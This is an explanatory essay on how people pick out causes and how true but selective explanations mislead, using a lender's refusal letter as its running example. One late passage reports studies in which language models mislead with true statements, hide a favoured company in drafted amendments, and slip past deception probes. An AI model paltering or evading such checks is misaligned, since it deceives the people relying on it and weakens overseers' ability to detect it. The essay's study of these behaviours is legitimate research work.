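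Blame may still have an effect of its own. Alicke gave 174 students one of two stories about John, who is driving at about 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone when he hits another car and injures its driver. The speed and the collision are the same in both stories, but in one John is hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and in the other to hide a vial of cocaine. When asked for the primary cause of the accident, 43 of the 87 students who read about the present named John, compared with 69 of the 87 who read about the cocaine.

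Versions of the story also differed in what else had contributed to the crash. When oil on the road had kept John from stopping in time, 47 of 58 students named him, and when a branch had covered a stop sign, 40 did. But when the other driver had ignored a stop sign, only 25 named John. *Causal superseding*, by Kominsky and colleagues (2015), examines how one person's conduct affects judgements about another. In one of their stories, a motion detector goes off only when two people are in the room, and Suzy and Billy walk in together. Participants considered Suzy less of a cause if Billy was not supposed to be there, although she had done the same thing.

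The same should hold for a lender and an applicant. If people thought it was improper or unusual for the lender to raise the cut-off, they would probably see Ana's applications as less of a cause. Leaving out the cut-off could therefore make the two reasons in the letter look stronger.

### A measure that swaps Ana and the lender

Icard and colleagues turned these findings into a three-step formula for how strongly a factor will seem to have caused an outcome. They assume people imagine alternatives to what happened, and imagine normal ones more often. Normality here combines how often something happens with whether it is supposed to happen. In the formula, c is the normality of the factor and a is the normality of its partner, each between 0 and 1.

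1. With probability 1 − c, a person imagines the factor missing, keeps its partner in place, and asks whether the outcome would still have happened. Call the chance that it would not N, for necessity.
2. With probability c, the person imagines the factor present, lets its partner vary as it normally does, and asks whether the outcome would follow. Call the chance that it would S, for sufficiency.
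3. The strength of the factor is the weighted sum (1 − c)N + cS.

When the outcome needs both factors, removing one always prevents it, so N is 1. The factor alone produces the outcome only if its partner turns up, so S is a. The formula becomes

(1 − c) + ca

Suppose a fire needs both a lightning strike, which is rare (probability 0.1), and dry leaves, which are common (probability 0.9). The lightning scores 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, and the leaves score 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19. Most people would say the lightning caused the fire, which matches its higher score.

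The result changes if either factor is enough and both are present. Removing one doesn't change the outcome, so N is 0, and each produces the outcome by itself, so S is 1. The strength is then c. The rare factor scores 0.1 and the common one 0.9, so an abnormal factor should seem *less* of a cause. Icard and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had considered this prediction, so they tested it in two experiments, each with 480 people recruited online and four different stories. In the first, the abnormal factor was an act that broke a rule, and in the second it was an unlikely event. After they excluded people who had misunderstood the story, 426 remained in the first experiment and 370 in the second. The table gives average agreement, from 1 to 7, that the factor caused the outcome.

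| | Factor abnormal | Factor normal |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking, both factors needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Rule-breaking, either factor enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Unlikely event, both factors needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Unlikely event, either factor enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The direction reversed as predicted, for broken rules as well as for unlikely events.

Ana's refusal required both factors. Without the recent applications she would have passed at 600, and under the old cut-off she would have passed even with them. So the formula applies, using invented numbers for how normal each factor is.

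| Point of view | Strength of applications | Strength of cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Three applications are unusual (0.1), a cut-off of 600 is normal (0.9) | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Three quotes for a car loan are normal (0.9), a rise of 50 points is unusual (0.1) | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Both are unusual (0.1 each) | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Ana's file, the points table and the cut-off are the same in every row. The lender and Ana could agree on all of them and still give opposite answers about the cause, because they disagree about what is normal.

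The formula predicts how people judge, and Icard and colleagues don't offer it as a theory of what causal strength really is. They tested only which way ratings would move, so 0.99 shouldn't be read as 99% of the cause. The formula also predicts that when a refusal has two independent grounds, people will tend to name the more ordinary one and overlook the other. But the family excluded from public housing both by its assets and by the home it already owned needs to know both grounds.

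The formula doesn't fit every result. Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?* discusses an experiment by Tobias Gerstenberg and Thomas Icard in which participants watched two balls roll towards a third. In some versions, the third ball went through a gate only if both of the others got past obstacles. When the obstacles stopped both, the formula predicted that people would name the ball that usually got stopped, but they chose each ball about half the time. This makes the formula harder to apply to Ana's case, since one can also describe a refusal as a loan that didn't happen.

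In another experiment that Woodward reviews, by Tadeg Quillien and Christopher Lucas, a player wins by drawing coloured balls from at least two of three urns. One urn has 1 coloured ball out of 20, another has 10 and the last has 19. The player draws a coloured ball from all three. Participants gave the highest causal rating to the urn with 10, which was neither the least nor the most likely to produce a coloured ball. Ana's refusal had five conditions behind it, so it would be rash to predict exactly which one people would name.

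### Concept, bias or a different question

Researchers agree that norms influence these answers but disagree about why. Hitchcock and Knobe think the influence is a useful part of how causal thinking works. An outcome depends on many factors, so there are many possible ways to prevent it. By calling one factor "the cause", people direct attention to the one worth changing. For example, it makes more sense to stop professors taking pens than to ration the assistants' pens, and to put a misplaced wire back than to rearrange the machine around it.

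In *Causation, Norm Violation and Culpable Control*, Alicke, Rose and Bloom argue that when people want to blame someone for their conduct or motives, they exaggerate that person's causal role to justify the blame. They reject the claim that the drug story rules this out, because readers may disapprove of the doctor for risking a patient's life even though the patient recovers, and because Hitchcock and Knobe had not tested a version in which the patient dies. But Alicke, Rose and Bloom accept that norms rather than blame almost certainly explain most judgements about events without human agents, such as the wires.

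In *How Prescriptive Norms Influence Causal Inferences*, Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann (2016) suggest that participants may take "Did Smith cause the problem?" as a question about whether he is accountable for it, rather than about what his act contributed. Accountability depends on whether someone broke a rule, but also on whether they knew the rule and acted on purpose. In five experiments, people's choices of a cause followed this pattern, which favoured Samland and Waldmann's explanation over the other two. On this reading, the word "cause" is ambiguous, and norms don't change people's understanding of what produced what.

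None of these explanations fits all the findings. Icard and colleagues found that a rule-breaker seems less of a cause when either factor alone is enough to cause the outcome, which should not happen if people simply exaggerate the role of anyone they disapprove of. Accountability can't explain the wires, or the rolling balls, for which Gerstenberg and Icard found effects of normality without any agents or rules. A theory based on normality alone has trouble with John's cocaine, because speeding broke the same rule in both versions and he would have avoided the crash by driving slowly in either. *Following the FAD* tested three formal theories of causation on variations of a simple story. All three failed to match people's answers, although two took account of what is normal, which is more evidence that normality is not enough. The paper's proposed repair draws on the view that everyday judgments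 about causes are tied to responsibility.

Several processes probably affect causal judgments, as Icard and colleagues allow. In one of their stories, where the outcome was good, breaking a rule raised the causal rating less than in the others. They suggest people may have been reluctant to give a wrongdoer credit.

Woodward argues that norms don't affect every causal judgment. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first, her rock broke it and his didn't, regardless of who usually throws rocks or who had permission to. A forthcoming experiment with simulated collisions supports this. The ratings did not change with how often each object normally caused the effect. Norms therefore seem mainly to affect which of several real causes people pick out, and much less whether something was a cause at all.

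Omissions are harder. People say that the gardener's failure to water the plants killed them, and that the Queen's failure did not, though either could have saved them. Here a duty seems to decide whether something counts as a cause at all. If Ana complained that the lender had failed to warn people about the higher cut-off, that failure might count as a cause only if the lender had a duty to warn them.

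The lender raised the cut-off, so it can't dismiss the change as an omission. By Mackie's test, the higher cut-off was a condition of the refusal in the same way as Ana's applications were.

### How the letter makes Ana responsible

When the lender cites Ana's applications and leaves out the cut-off, it treats its own new standard as normal and her conduct as the departure from it. The phrase "too many recent applications" also suggests that she broke a rule about how many she could make. Nobody had set a limit, and the same three applications would not have ruled out a loan a month earlier. "Three recent applications" would state the same fact without implying that she broke a rule.

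The lender could reasonably reply that lenders may decide how much risk to take, and that applicants have to meet whatever standard applies on the day. Perhaps more customers had stopped repaying their loans, so that a cut-off of 550 had become reckless. Job applicants don't usually say that the employer's requirements caused their rejection. This may well be a good justification for the higher cut-off, but it is an argument about what the lender was entitled to do. The lender would have to make it openly, and applicants could ask for the figures. If the lender leaves the cut-off out of its explanation, it gets the benefit of the argument without having to make it.

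Defining a cause as the thing worth changing doesn't settle the matter either, because what is worth changing depends on the goal. Someone who wants Ana to qualify under the current rules should look at her applications. Someone who wants the lender to accept more people like her should look at the cut-off, since lowering it would help everyone with 550 to 599 points. Someone who wants fewer unpaid loans may not want to change the cut-off. Calling the professor the cause in the pen example assumes that he should obey the rule. This hardly matters because nearly everyone agrees that he should, but there is no such agreement between Ana and her lender.

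None of this makes the lender blameworthy. It could tell Ana that it had raised its required score without admitting wrongdoing, just as she could acknowledge her three applications without apologising for them. A lender that mentioned both the higher score and the applications would still be selecting among causes, but it would no longer be deciding, by leaving one out, whether it or Ana had to change.

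### What is left when the comparison is fixed

Once the comparison is settled, identifying a cause requires much less moral judgement. Woodward argues that people ask different causal questions for different purposes, but that each question can still have an objectively correct answer. Whether people think the lender greedy or prudent, they would have to agree that Ana's applications explain why it lent to Ben and not to her, and that the cut-off explains why it refused her this month and not last month. These are difference-makers in Lipton's sense, and people can find them without knowing what is normal or who is to blame. If a comparison has several differences, however, people still have to choose among them.

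So the line is partly factual and partly moral. The facts determine which conditions the refusal depended on and which of them differ between two given cases. But choosing which two cases to compare involves a judgement about how things ought to be, and the lender has a stake in that choice. Normally the person who asks "why?" also chooses the comparison, and Ana has the best claim to do so here because the explanation is for her. But she is unlikely to choose a comparison with last month unless she knows that the cut-off has changed.

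Lawmakers can separate causes from background conditions on behalf of the person explaining a decision, but they still have to choose where to draw the line. The official commentary on American credit notices has lenders compare applicants with each other, which puts the lender's standard into Mackie's causal field. In effect, its drafters decided to treat a lender's policy, but not an applicant's finances, as background.

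A rule that also required lenders to disclose recent changes in the cut-off would add a second comparison, between the applicant's file now and the same file under the earlier cut-off. Ana and the lender could then argue openly about whether her applications or the cut-off should change.

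## When a true but selective explanation wrongs the person who gets it

Ana can argue about the cut-off only if she knows it has moved. Nothing in the lender's letter is false, and every explanation leaves something out, so she needs a way to tell an ordinary short answer from a deceptive one.

People lie when they assert something they believe to be false, usually to make someone else believe it. A clerk who passes on a wrong figure in good faith isn't lying. People mislead when they cause a false belief without lying, which they can do by accident. Paltering is deliberately misleading someone using only true statements. Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, distinguish it from what they call lying by omission, which is passively letting someone go on believing something false. Many philosophers wouldn't call such an omission lying, since the speaker asserts nothing.

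Suppose Ana phones the lender and asks whether its requirements are the same as last month.

| | What the employee does |
|---|---|
| Lie | Replies, "Yes, nothing has changed." |
| Palter | Replies, "We've scored everyone on the same five factors for years." |
| Omission | Doesn't react when Ana adds, "I suppose they're the same as ever," and changes the subject |
| Honest short answer | Replies, "No, we raised the required score." |

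The honest answer is shorter than the palter, so the lender can't blame lack of space. The distinctions are also fairly easy to grasp. Rogers and colleagues gave 100 people definitions and nine examples to sort, and on average people sorted 7.9 correctly.

### How a true sentence conveys more than its words

Paul Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) explains how the palter works. People in a conversation normally expect each other to cooperate by being truthful, informative, relevant and clear. When a remark seems to fall short, listeners look for a further thought, which Grice called an implicature, that would make it reasonable. In his example, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a job in philosophy, and mentions only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader reasons that the teacher must know more, and would have praised the student's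 philosophy if it were any good.

Ana can reason about her letter in the same way. The lender knows why it refused her, it is supposed to tell her the main reasons, and it named two. The lender would have mentioned anything else that mattered as much, so she can conclude that nothing else did. Each step is sensible, but the conclusion is false, because she would have got the loan if the cut-off had not risen.

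Speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves, and Grice used this as a test. The lender could have written, "We refused you because of your recent applications and your debt, and because we raised our required score last month." The second half doesn't contradict the first, so the lender can truthfully deny having asserted that its requirements were unchanged.

Listeners draw these conclusions only if they expect cooperation. Few people infer from a car advertisement that the car has no faults. Ana's interests partly conflict with the lender's, but she should not have to read its letter as sceptically as an advertisement. The law requires lenders to give reasons so that applicants can use them, and having to treat those reasons as advertising would defeat that purpose.

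### What listeners infer from the cause they hear

*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* argues that several hallmarks of explanation emerge from conversation, given a minimal assumption about what "why" and "because" communicate. In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg tested what listeners learn from an explanation beyond its words. In their opening example, your flatmate Suzy has to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. She knows one subject well and the other badly, but you have forgotten which. She tells you that she got in because she passed anatomy. You would probably conclude that anatomy was her bad subject. When an outcome needs two causes, people tend to cite the abnormal one, and a listener who shares this habit can infer that the cited cause was abnormal.

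In the first experiment, 154 of the 210 people recruited online passed the checks. They watched animated versions of either the rolling balls or the motion-detector story from earlier experiments. In the rolling-ball animations, one ball got past its obstacle 80% of the time and the other 20%. In the motion-detector animations, one of two employees was supposed to stay away. The outcome needed both causes in some versions and only one in others, but both causes always occurred.

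Participants first chose an explanation themselves. When both causes were necessary, 89% cited the abnormal one, meaning the unlikely ball or the employee who should have stayed away. When either was enough, only 32% did. They then learned that a man had watched a similar scene and cited one ball or person as the cause. They guessed whether that cause was normal or abnormal, on a scale from 0 (definitely normal) to 100 (definitely abnormal). The average rating was 85 when both causes were necessary and 41 when either was enough.

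The second experiment, with 143 people after exclusions, reversed the task. Participants knew which cause was abnormal and had to infer whether the outcome had needed both causes, on a scale where 100 meant it definitely had. The average rating was 74 when Ben cited the abnormal cause and 27 when he cited the normal one.

Probability theory predicts roughly this. In the second experiment, people cited the abnormal cause 87% of the time when both were necessary and 33% of the time when either was enough. If a listener considers the two possibilities equally likely beforehand and then hears the abnormal cause, the probability that both were necessary is

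0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 0.725,

which is close to the average rating of 74. For the normal cause the same calculation gives 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 0.16, so participants drew the right conclusion there but more cautiously. Their conclusions were also strongest when their own choices of explanation had followed the usual pattern. Listeners seem to ask themselves what they would have said in the speaker's place.

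Ana's refusal depended on both her recent applications and a cut-off of 600. If she hears only about the applications, she will tend to infer that they were the unusual part and that the lender's standard was the usual one. But the lender, unlike Ben, chose its reasons by following the rules for American credit notices, under which the cut-off can't be a principal reason however unusual it is. A reader who knows these rules can't infer from the letter's omission of the cut-off whether it has changed. Ana doesn't know them, so she interprets the letter as she would an explanation given in conversation.

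The experiments were simpler than Ana's situation. Participants knew both causes, chose between two possible scenes, and had no reason to suspect Ben of an ulterior motive. Ana may not think of the cut-off at all. If so, the letter leaves in place a belief she already had, that the standard is unchanged.

She may also take the letter as advice. In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues had 590 people play a game with two switches, one much more likely to turn on than the other. After a round in which both turned on, a teammate asked why the team had won or lost a point. The teammate didn't know the chances and was about to adjust one switch. Participants could cite either switch or answer that both explanations were equally good. When one switch was the better one for the teammate to adjust, they tended to cite it. A model that combined usefulness to the teammate with accuracy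 predicted their choices better (a correlation of 0.81) than usefulness alone (0.61) or accuracy alone (0.47). In this model, the accurate answer was that both explanations were equally good.

The game tested only speakers. But if listeners interpret explanations based on what speakers usually do, Ana will hear "too many recent applications" as a suggestion to stop applying, wait and try again.

### Is misleading any better than lying?

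In *Lying, Deceiving, or Falsely Implicating*, Jonathan Adler (1997) discusses a reason many people think a misleading truth is less bad than a lie. The victim of a lie only has to believe what the liar asserts, while the victim of a misleading truth also draws a mistaken conclusion, and adults are responsible for their own conclusions. On this argument, the lender is responsible for telling Ana "too many recent applications", which is true, but she is responsible for concluding that she'll get the loan if she waits.

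Sam Berstler's *What's the Good of Language?* (2019) defends the distinction between lying and misleading on grounds of fairness. Following David Lewis, Berstler holds that words keep their meanings because speakers maintain a convention of truthfulness and trust. Everyone benefits from this convention, so liars, who break it, are unfair in roughly the way that fare-dodgers are. People who mislead with the truth keep to the convention, so although they may still wrong their hearers, they aren't unfair in this way. Jonathan Webber's *Liar!* (2013) also condemns lying more strongly than misleading, because lying does more damage to the speaker's credibility. You can still rely on the literal words of someone you've caught misleading you with true statements, but not on those of someone you've caught lying.

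Jennifer Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), doubts that misleading is generally any better than lying. In one example, a man tries to kill a dinner guest with a severe peanut allergy by cooking with peanut oil. The guest asks whether he put any peanuts in the meal, and he truthfully answers that he didn't. It would be absurd to think his act even slightly better because he avoided a lie. Saul also replies to the argument about the hearer's responsibility. Someone who walks through a dangerous area at night may be careless, but a mugger who attacks them is no less guilty. Saul does accept that choosing to mislead rather than lie can reveal something about a person's character, and that the difference may matter in special settings such as courtrooms.

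In *Better Lie!* (2014), Clea Rees argues that misleading someone with the truth is usually worse than lying, because it exploits a greater trust. A liar relies on the hearer only to accept an assertion, while someone who misleads also relies on the hearer to work out what a cooperative speaker must have meant.

Rees's argument fits Ana's case well, because Ana goes wrong by taking the letter seriously and thinking about it. Berstler's argument is a weaker defence of the lender than it seems, because credit notices depend on a second convention, established by law, that the reasons listed are the ones that mattered most. A lender that listed true but trivial reasons would exploit this convention while breaking it. Ana's lender didn't do this, since its two reasons were her largest shortfalls compared with applicants who only just passed. Webber's argument is awkward for lenders, because if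 applicants learn to believe only the literal words of a refusal letter, they can no longer use it to work out what to do next.

### When the hearer can't ask again

The argument about the hearer's responsibility is most convincing when the hearer is an expert who can ask follow-up questions. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer had asked the film producer Samuel Bronston under oath whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had had an account there for about six months. That was true, but he had also had a personal account. The US Supreme Court held that he had not committed perjury, because it was up to the lawyer to notice that Bronston had not answered the question and to ask it again.

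Ana has almost none of the lawyer's advantages. She can't see the lender's records, she isn't trained to spot an evasive answer, and nobody has to answer her next question under oath. The lender chose which question to answer, and it wrote its letter in advance for thousands of people, perhaps with legal advice, so it can't excuse a misleading phrase as a slip of the tongue. These differences shift responsibility for the false belief towards the lender.

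They also make it matter less to Ana whether the lender lied to her or misled her. She can't check the lender's words or what they imply, and she loses the same months if she relies on either.

### What palterers gain and what it costs them

Paltering appears to be common in business. Rogers and colleagues surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course, and 52% reported paltering in some or most of their negotiations. Lying by omission was about as common (57%), but only 21% reported lying outright that often. About a third considered their palters honest, compared with 5% who considered their lies honest.

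These survey figures need some caution because Francesca Gino co-wrote the paper. Harvard University concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other work, which she denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors state that she was involved in collecting the survey data. For the paper's other studies, three state that she was not involved in collecting the data, and the fourth doesn't know.

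In one of those other studies, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. When a buyer asked about problems, everyone could tell the truth, but half had the alternative of lying and half had the alternative of paltering by describing how well the car had started in the cold. The lie gave them an 80% chance of a sale, the palter 60%, and the truth 30%. Even so, 71% of those who could palter did, compared with 55% of those who could lie, so people seem willing to accept a lower chance of a sale to feel that they haven't lied.

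Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, worked almost as well as lying when 80 students sold an imaginary property face to face. The buyers, who worked for the researchers, planned to use the land commercially, which made it more valuable. Some admitted this, some denied it, and others paltered, for example by saying that they had only ever developed residential property.

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty once sellers knew (1–7) |
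|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The differences between paltering and lying were too small to be statistically reliable. Before the sellers learned the truth, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Afterwards, their willingness to negotiate with the same buyer again fell by about two points on a seven-point scale in both deceived groups.

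In an online version with 98 pairs, buyers told to palter rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7 on average, but the sellers they had dealt with rated it at 2.8. Paltering also didn't increase buyers' profits overall. Buyers who reached a deal by paltering made $1.6 million more on average, but 15% of the pairs in that group failed to agree, compared with 2% in the honest group, and this cancelled the gain. In another study, people judged their own paltering more harshly when it answered a direct question than when they volunteered it.

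A lender's letter differs from a negotiation, where both sides expect some bluffing. But the gap between the two sides' judgements is a good reason not to let lenders judge the honesty of their own letters, since a manager who checks that each reason is true may sincerely see nothing wrong. Paltering also hurts the palterer's reputation only if it is discovered, and Ana probably won't discover it. Her letter is closer to an answer to a direct question, because the law makes the lender explain why it refused her.

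### Half-truths and silence in law

American securities law makes a distinction that is useful here. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored fuel oil, including a type with about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for ships' fuel, starting in 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the high-sulphur oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

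Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which bans untrue statements about important facts in connection with buying or selling securities, as well as omissions that make a company's statements misleading. The Court unanimously held that the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Half-truths "state the truth only so far as it goes" and leave out critical qualifying information. A pure omission is silence in circumstances that give it no special meaning. Investors who sue under this rule must identify a statement that the omission made misleading, even if another rule required the company to disclose the missing information. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still punish the company for breaking that disclosure rule.

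The Court left lower courts to decide what counts as a half-truth, according to *Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation*, Law360's news page on the case. The rule doesn't apply to letters refusing credit, so Ana couldn't sue under it, but the comparison favours her. If the lender had refused her and told her only that she could ask for reasons, its silence about the cut-off would have been close to a pure omission. Once it gave reasons, it became fair to ask what else she needed to know to avoid misreading them.

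If the only rule is a ban on half-truths, it is safer for a lender to say nothing than to give a partial explanation. American credit law addresses this by requiring lenders to give reasons, at least when an applicant asks. Applicants need both rules, because a lender required to give reasons could still give misleading ones.

Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must also show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. Consumer law can be less demanding. The Federal Trade Commission doesn't have to prove intent. Under its 1983 policy on deception, it asks whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably and to affect what the consumer does.

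### Four tests for an omission

For Ana's letter, these ideas suggest four questions:

1. Could the lender foresee that a reasonable reader would form a false belief?
2. Does the belief matter to what she will do next?
3. Does the lender benefit from it?
4. Does the wording hint that the list of reasons is complete?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is no, the omission is usually harmless. If both answers are yes, the lender should correct the belief or change the wording. A careless lender can mislead applicants even at its own expense, but if the lender benefits, that is a reason to look for a motive. The answer to the fourth question affects how easily people are misled. "We refused you for the following reasons" suggests that there were no others, whereas "these two factors lowered your score most" doesn't.

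Whether a true explanation wrongs the person who gets it can depend on what the lender knows. Ana lost 45 points for her three recent applications. Suppose that if she waits until they drop off her record, she regains those points and earns another 10 for her longer credit history, which would bring her to 615. If the lender has no plans to change the cut-off, "too many recent applications" implies that waiting may well help, and it would. But suppose the credit committee has already voted to raise the cut-off to 620 next month. The letter is still true, but Ana may stop looking for a loan elsewhere, wait for months and then be refused again. If instead the committee raises the cut-off later because of unexpected losses, she is unlucky, but the lender didn't deceive her.

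The lender may have good reasons not to announce its plans, and it can keep them private if it tells applicants that a better score may not be enough next time. But after the committee has voted, it can't just add "our requirements may change", because that would be another half-truth, presenting a decision as only a possibility.

Other omissions from her letter give different results:

| What the lender leaves out | What Ana is likely to believe | What she may do as a result | Does it wrong her? |
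|---|---|---|---|
| How it added up her five scores | Nothing false | Nothing different | No |
| Her small shortfall on payment record | Paying on time doesn't matter much here | Take less care with a bill | Perhaps, and a list of all five factors would prevent it |
| That it counted three quotes for one car loan separately | It counted her applications correctly | Fail to dispute the count | Yes, if the lender knows that this often happens |
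| That it raised the cut-off last month | Its standard is the same as before | Fail to question the rise, or to try a lender that hasn't raised its own | Yes |

A lender can benefit from giving a brief explanation and still pass the tests. For example, it can withhold the exact points for each factor to prevent gaming without leading applicants to believe anything false.

Lenders can't predict how everyone will read a letter, and the tests only require them to consider reasonable readers. Someone who concludes from "too much debt" that the lender dislikes her has no grounds for complaint. But lenders can easily foresee that people who are told why they were rejected will assume they would be approved if they fixed the problem.

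### Misleading without meaning to

Nobody at the lender may have intended this. Suppose lawyers approved the standard reasons years ago, the credit committee raised the cut-off last month, and a program inserts the two largest shortfalls into each letter. The lawyers don't know about the committee's decision, and the committee never reads the letters. None of them has paltered, because paltering requires intent, but Ana still has the same false belief.

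Intent affects how much we should blame the people involved. It has less effect on what the lender owes Ana, because the lender set up the process and could have compared the letters with the committee's decisions. Once applicants start complaining that they waited for nothing, the lender can no longer claim it didn't know about the problem.

Software raises the same problem. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues that current AI systems can't lie, because lying implies knowing the truth and deliberately departing from it. Ana's four questions apply whether or not this is right, because they concern what the reader will believe and what the lender could foresee. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training rewards language models for sounding confident and helpful whether or not what they write is well founded. Its examples are false statements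 by older models, but the same rewards could favour true statements that reassure the reader.

There is some direct evidence that language models palter, or mislead with true statements. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Kaiqu Liang and colleagues counted paltering as one of four ways in which language models show indifference to the truth. They found that training models on human feedback made such behaviour more common, and that prompting models to reason step by step increased paltering in particular. They tested older models, so the rates may be different now. In *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2025), Atharvan Dogra and colleagues had models play lobbyists who drafted amendments to real bills to benefit a particular company without letting another model identify it. The models often managed this through phrasing alone, and repeated attempts raised their success rate by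 up to 40 percentage points. The researchers had given these models a reason to hide something. The 20 models that Arunkumar tested had no such instruction, but they still gave refused applicants true reasons that were useless to act on.

Tools for catching dishonest models may miss statements that are true but misleading. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when the model asserts something it believes to be false. This method catches many serious kinds of misbehaviour, but the paper expressly excludes misleading statements that are true. If a lender used such a probe to check letters written by a language model, the probe might not flag Ana's.

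A chatbot might not correct her either. If she asked one, "So I only have to wait six months?", it would need to tell her plainly that six months might not be enough. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) describes language models' responses to factual errors as ambiguous and ineffective, and such a response could leave her as mistaken as an employee's silence would.

The lender could check for misleading letters without knowing what the writer believed or intended. It could show a letter to people who haven't seen the file, ask them what would happen if the applicant waited six months and applied again, and compare their answers with what it plans to do.

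## How much choice a model leaves to the person explaining it

A lender that finds its letter misleading can replace it with another true one, because there are usually several. Ana was 40 points short of the cut-off, and all of these statements about her refusal are true:

- With 185 points for her payment record instead of 145, she would have got the loan.
- With 135 points for the length of her credit history instead of 95, she would have got the loan.
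- With 135 points for debt instead of 95, she would have got the loan.
- With 95 points for recent applications instead of 55, she would have got the loan.

A fifth statement, about her income, would be false because she already has the maximum 170 points for it. The facts therefore rule out some explanations but don't determine which of the rest to give. The lender could also spread the missing 40 points over several factors, which gives 15 combinations of factors even before anyone decides how much to change each one.

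If the facts left only one good explanation, it would matter little that the lender writes the letter.

### Six choices behind a short explanation

Whoever explains Ana's refusal has to make at least six choices, and the letter needn't show any of them:

- Method: the lender can use a counterfactual explanation or feature attribution, and each comes in many versions.
- Comparison point: by comparing her with the right successful applicant, the lender could truthfully put any two of the four factors first. (American credit rules allow it fewer comparisons.)
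- Number of factors: compared with people who just passed, a letter with one reason would mention only her recent applications, and a letter with two would add her debt.
- Grouping: in the same comparison, Ana lost 20 points on debt and gained 15 on income. If the lender merges these into "finances", only 5 lost points remain and her debt drops out of sight. The other three factors, merged into "credit record", account for 40.
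- Distance measure: each of the four changes is worth 40 points. As a share of the factor's maximum, the change in payment record is the smallest (19%). As a share of the points she is still missing on the factor, it is the change in credit history (47%). If the measure is what she could change this month, it is debt.
- Model: the lender may have had several equally accurate models to choose from, which would have given different reasons for the same refusal.

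None of these choices requires a false statement, and a lender acting in good faith has to make them too.

### How the comparison point changes the ranking

Suppose Ana also applies to a second lender, whose model uses only two features:

score = 700 − 5 × applications × debt in thousands of dollars

Here, each application lowers the score by more points if the applicant owes more. Ana has three recent applications and owes $8,000, so she scores 580, below the 600 that this lender also requires.

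With only two features, Shapley values average just two orders of changing a reference applicant's data to Ana's. If Ana has *a* applications and debt *d*, and the reference applicant has *a*′ and *d*′, the contribution of her applications is

½[f(a, d′) − f(a′, d′)] + ½[f(a, d) − f(a′, d)]

where f is the score. Suppose the reference is a typical older applicant, with one application and $6,000 of debt, who scores 670.

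1. If the lender changes the applications first, the score falls by 60 to 610. Changing the debt then takes off another 30.
2. If it changes the debt first, the score falls by 10 to 660. Changing the applications then takes off another 80.

On average, the applications contribute −70 and the debt −20. These add up to −90, the whole difference between Ana's score and the reference applicant's.

If the reference is instead a typical younger applicant, with two applications and $2,000 of debt, who scores 680, the same calculation gives −25 for applications and −75 for debt. Ana's debt then becomes the main reason for her refusal. Lenders often use a group of reference applicants and average the results. A group with equal numbers of these older and younger applicants gives −47.5 for each feature, so the lender can make either feature the main reason by adding a few more applicants of one age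 group.

Other methods give further answers for the same score. Some report slopes, meaning how fast the score changes as a feature changes.

| Method | Applications | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, older reference applicant | −70 | −20 |
| Shapley values, younger reference applicant | −25 | −75 |
| Shapley values, equal numbers of both | −47.5 | −47.5 |
| Slope, per application and per $1,000 | −40 | −15 |
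| Slope, per application and per $10,000 | −40 | −150 |
| Slope multiplied by Ana's own value | −120 | −120 |

Every number in the table is correct. The first two rows are answers to different questions, and Ana could reasonably ask either. But if her letter reads "mainly because of your debt", she can't tell which question the lender chose.

Bordt and colleagues built a similar example with two groups of people, who could be men and women applying for credit. They explained one person's result twice, first using only that person's group as the reference and then using everyone. This change moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other, although the person and the model were the same.

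### When the tools disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often such differences arise in practice. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who used explanation tools in their daily work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists cared most about which features came top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the person. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

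The researchers then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. The methods included SHAP, a widely used tool for Shapley values, and LIME, which makes many small changes to a person's data and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. For a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger for German credit data with 20 features, and stronger still for news articles, where each word counted as a feature. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted features. But when LIME and SHAP ranked regions of photographs, their rankings had a correlation of 0.90.

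About two dozen researchers and engineers looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to settle the conflict.

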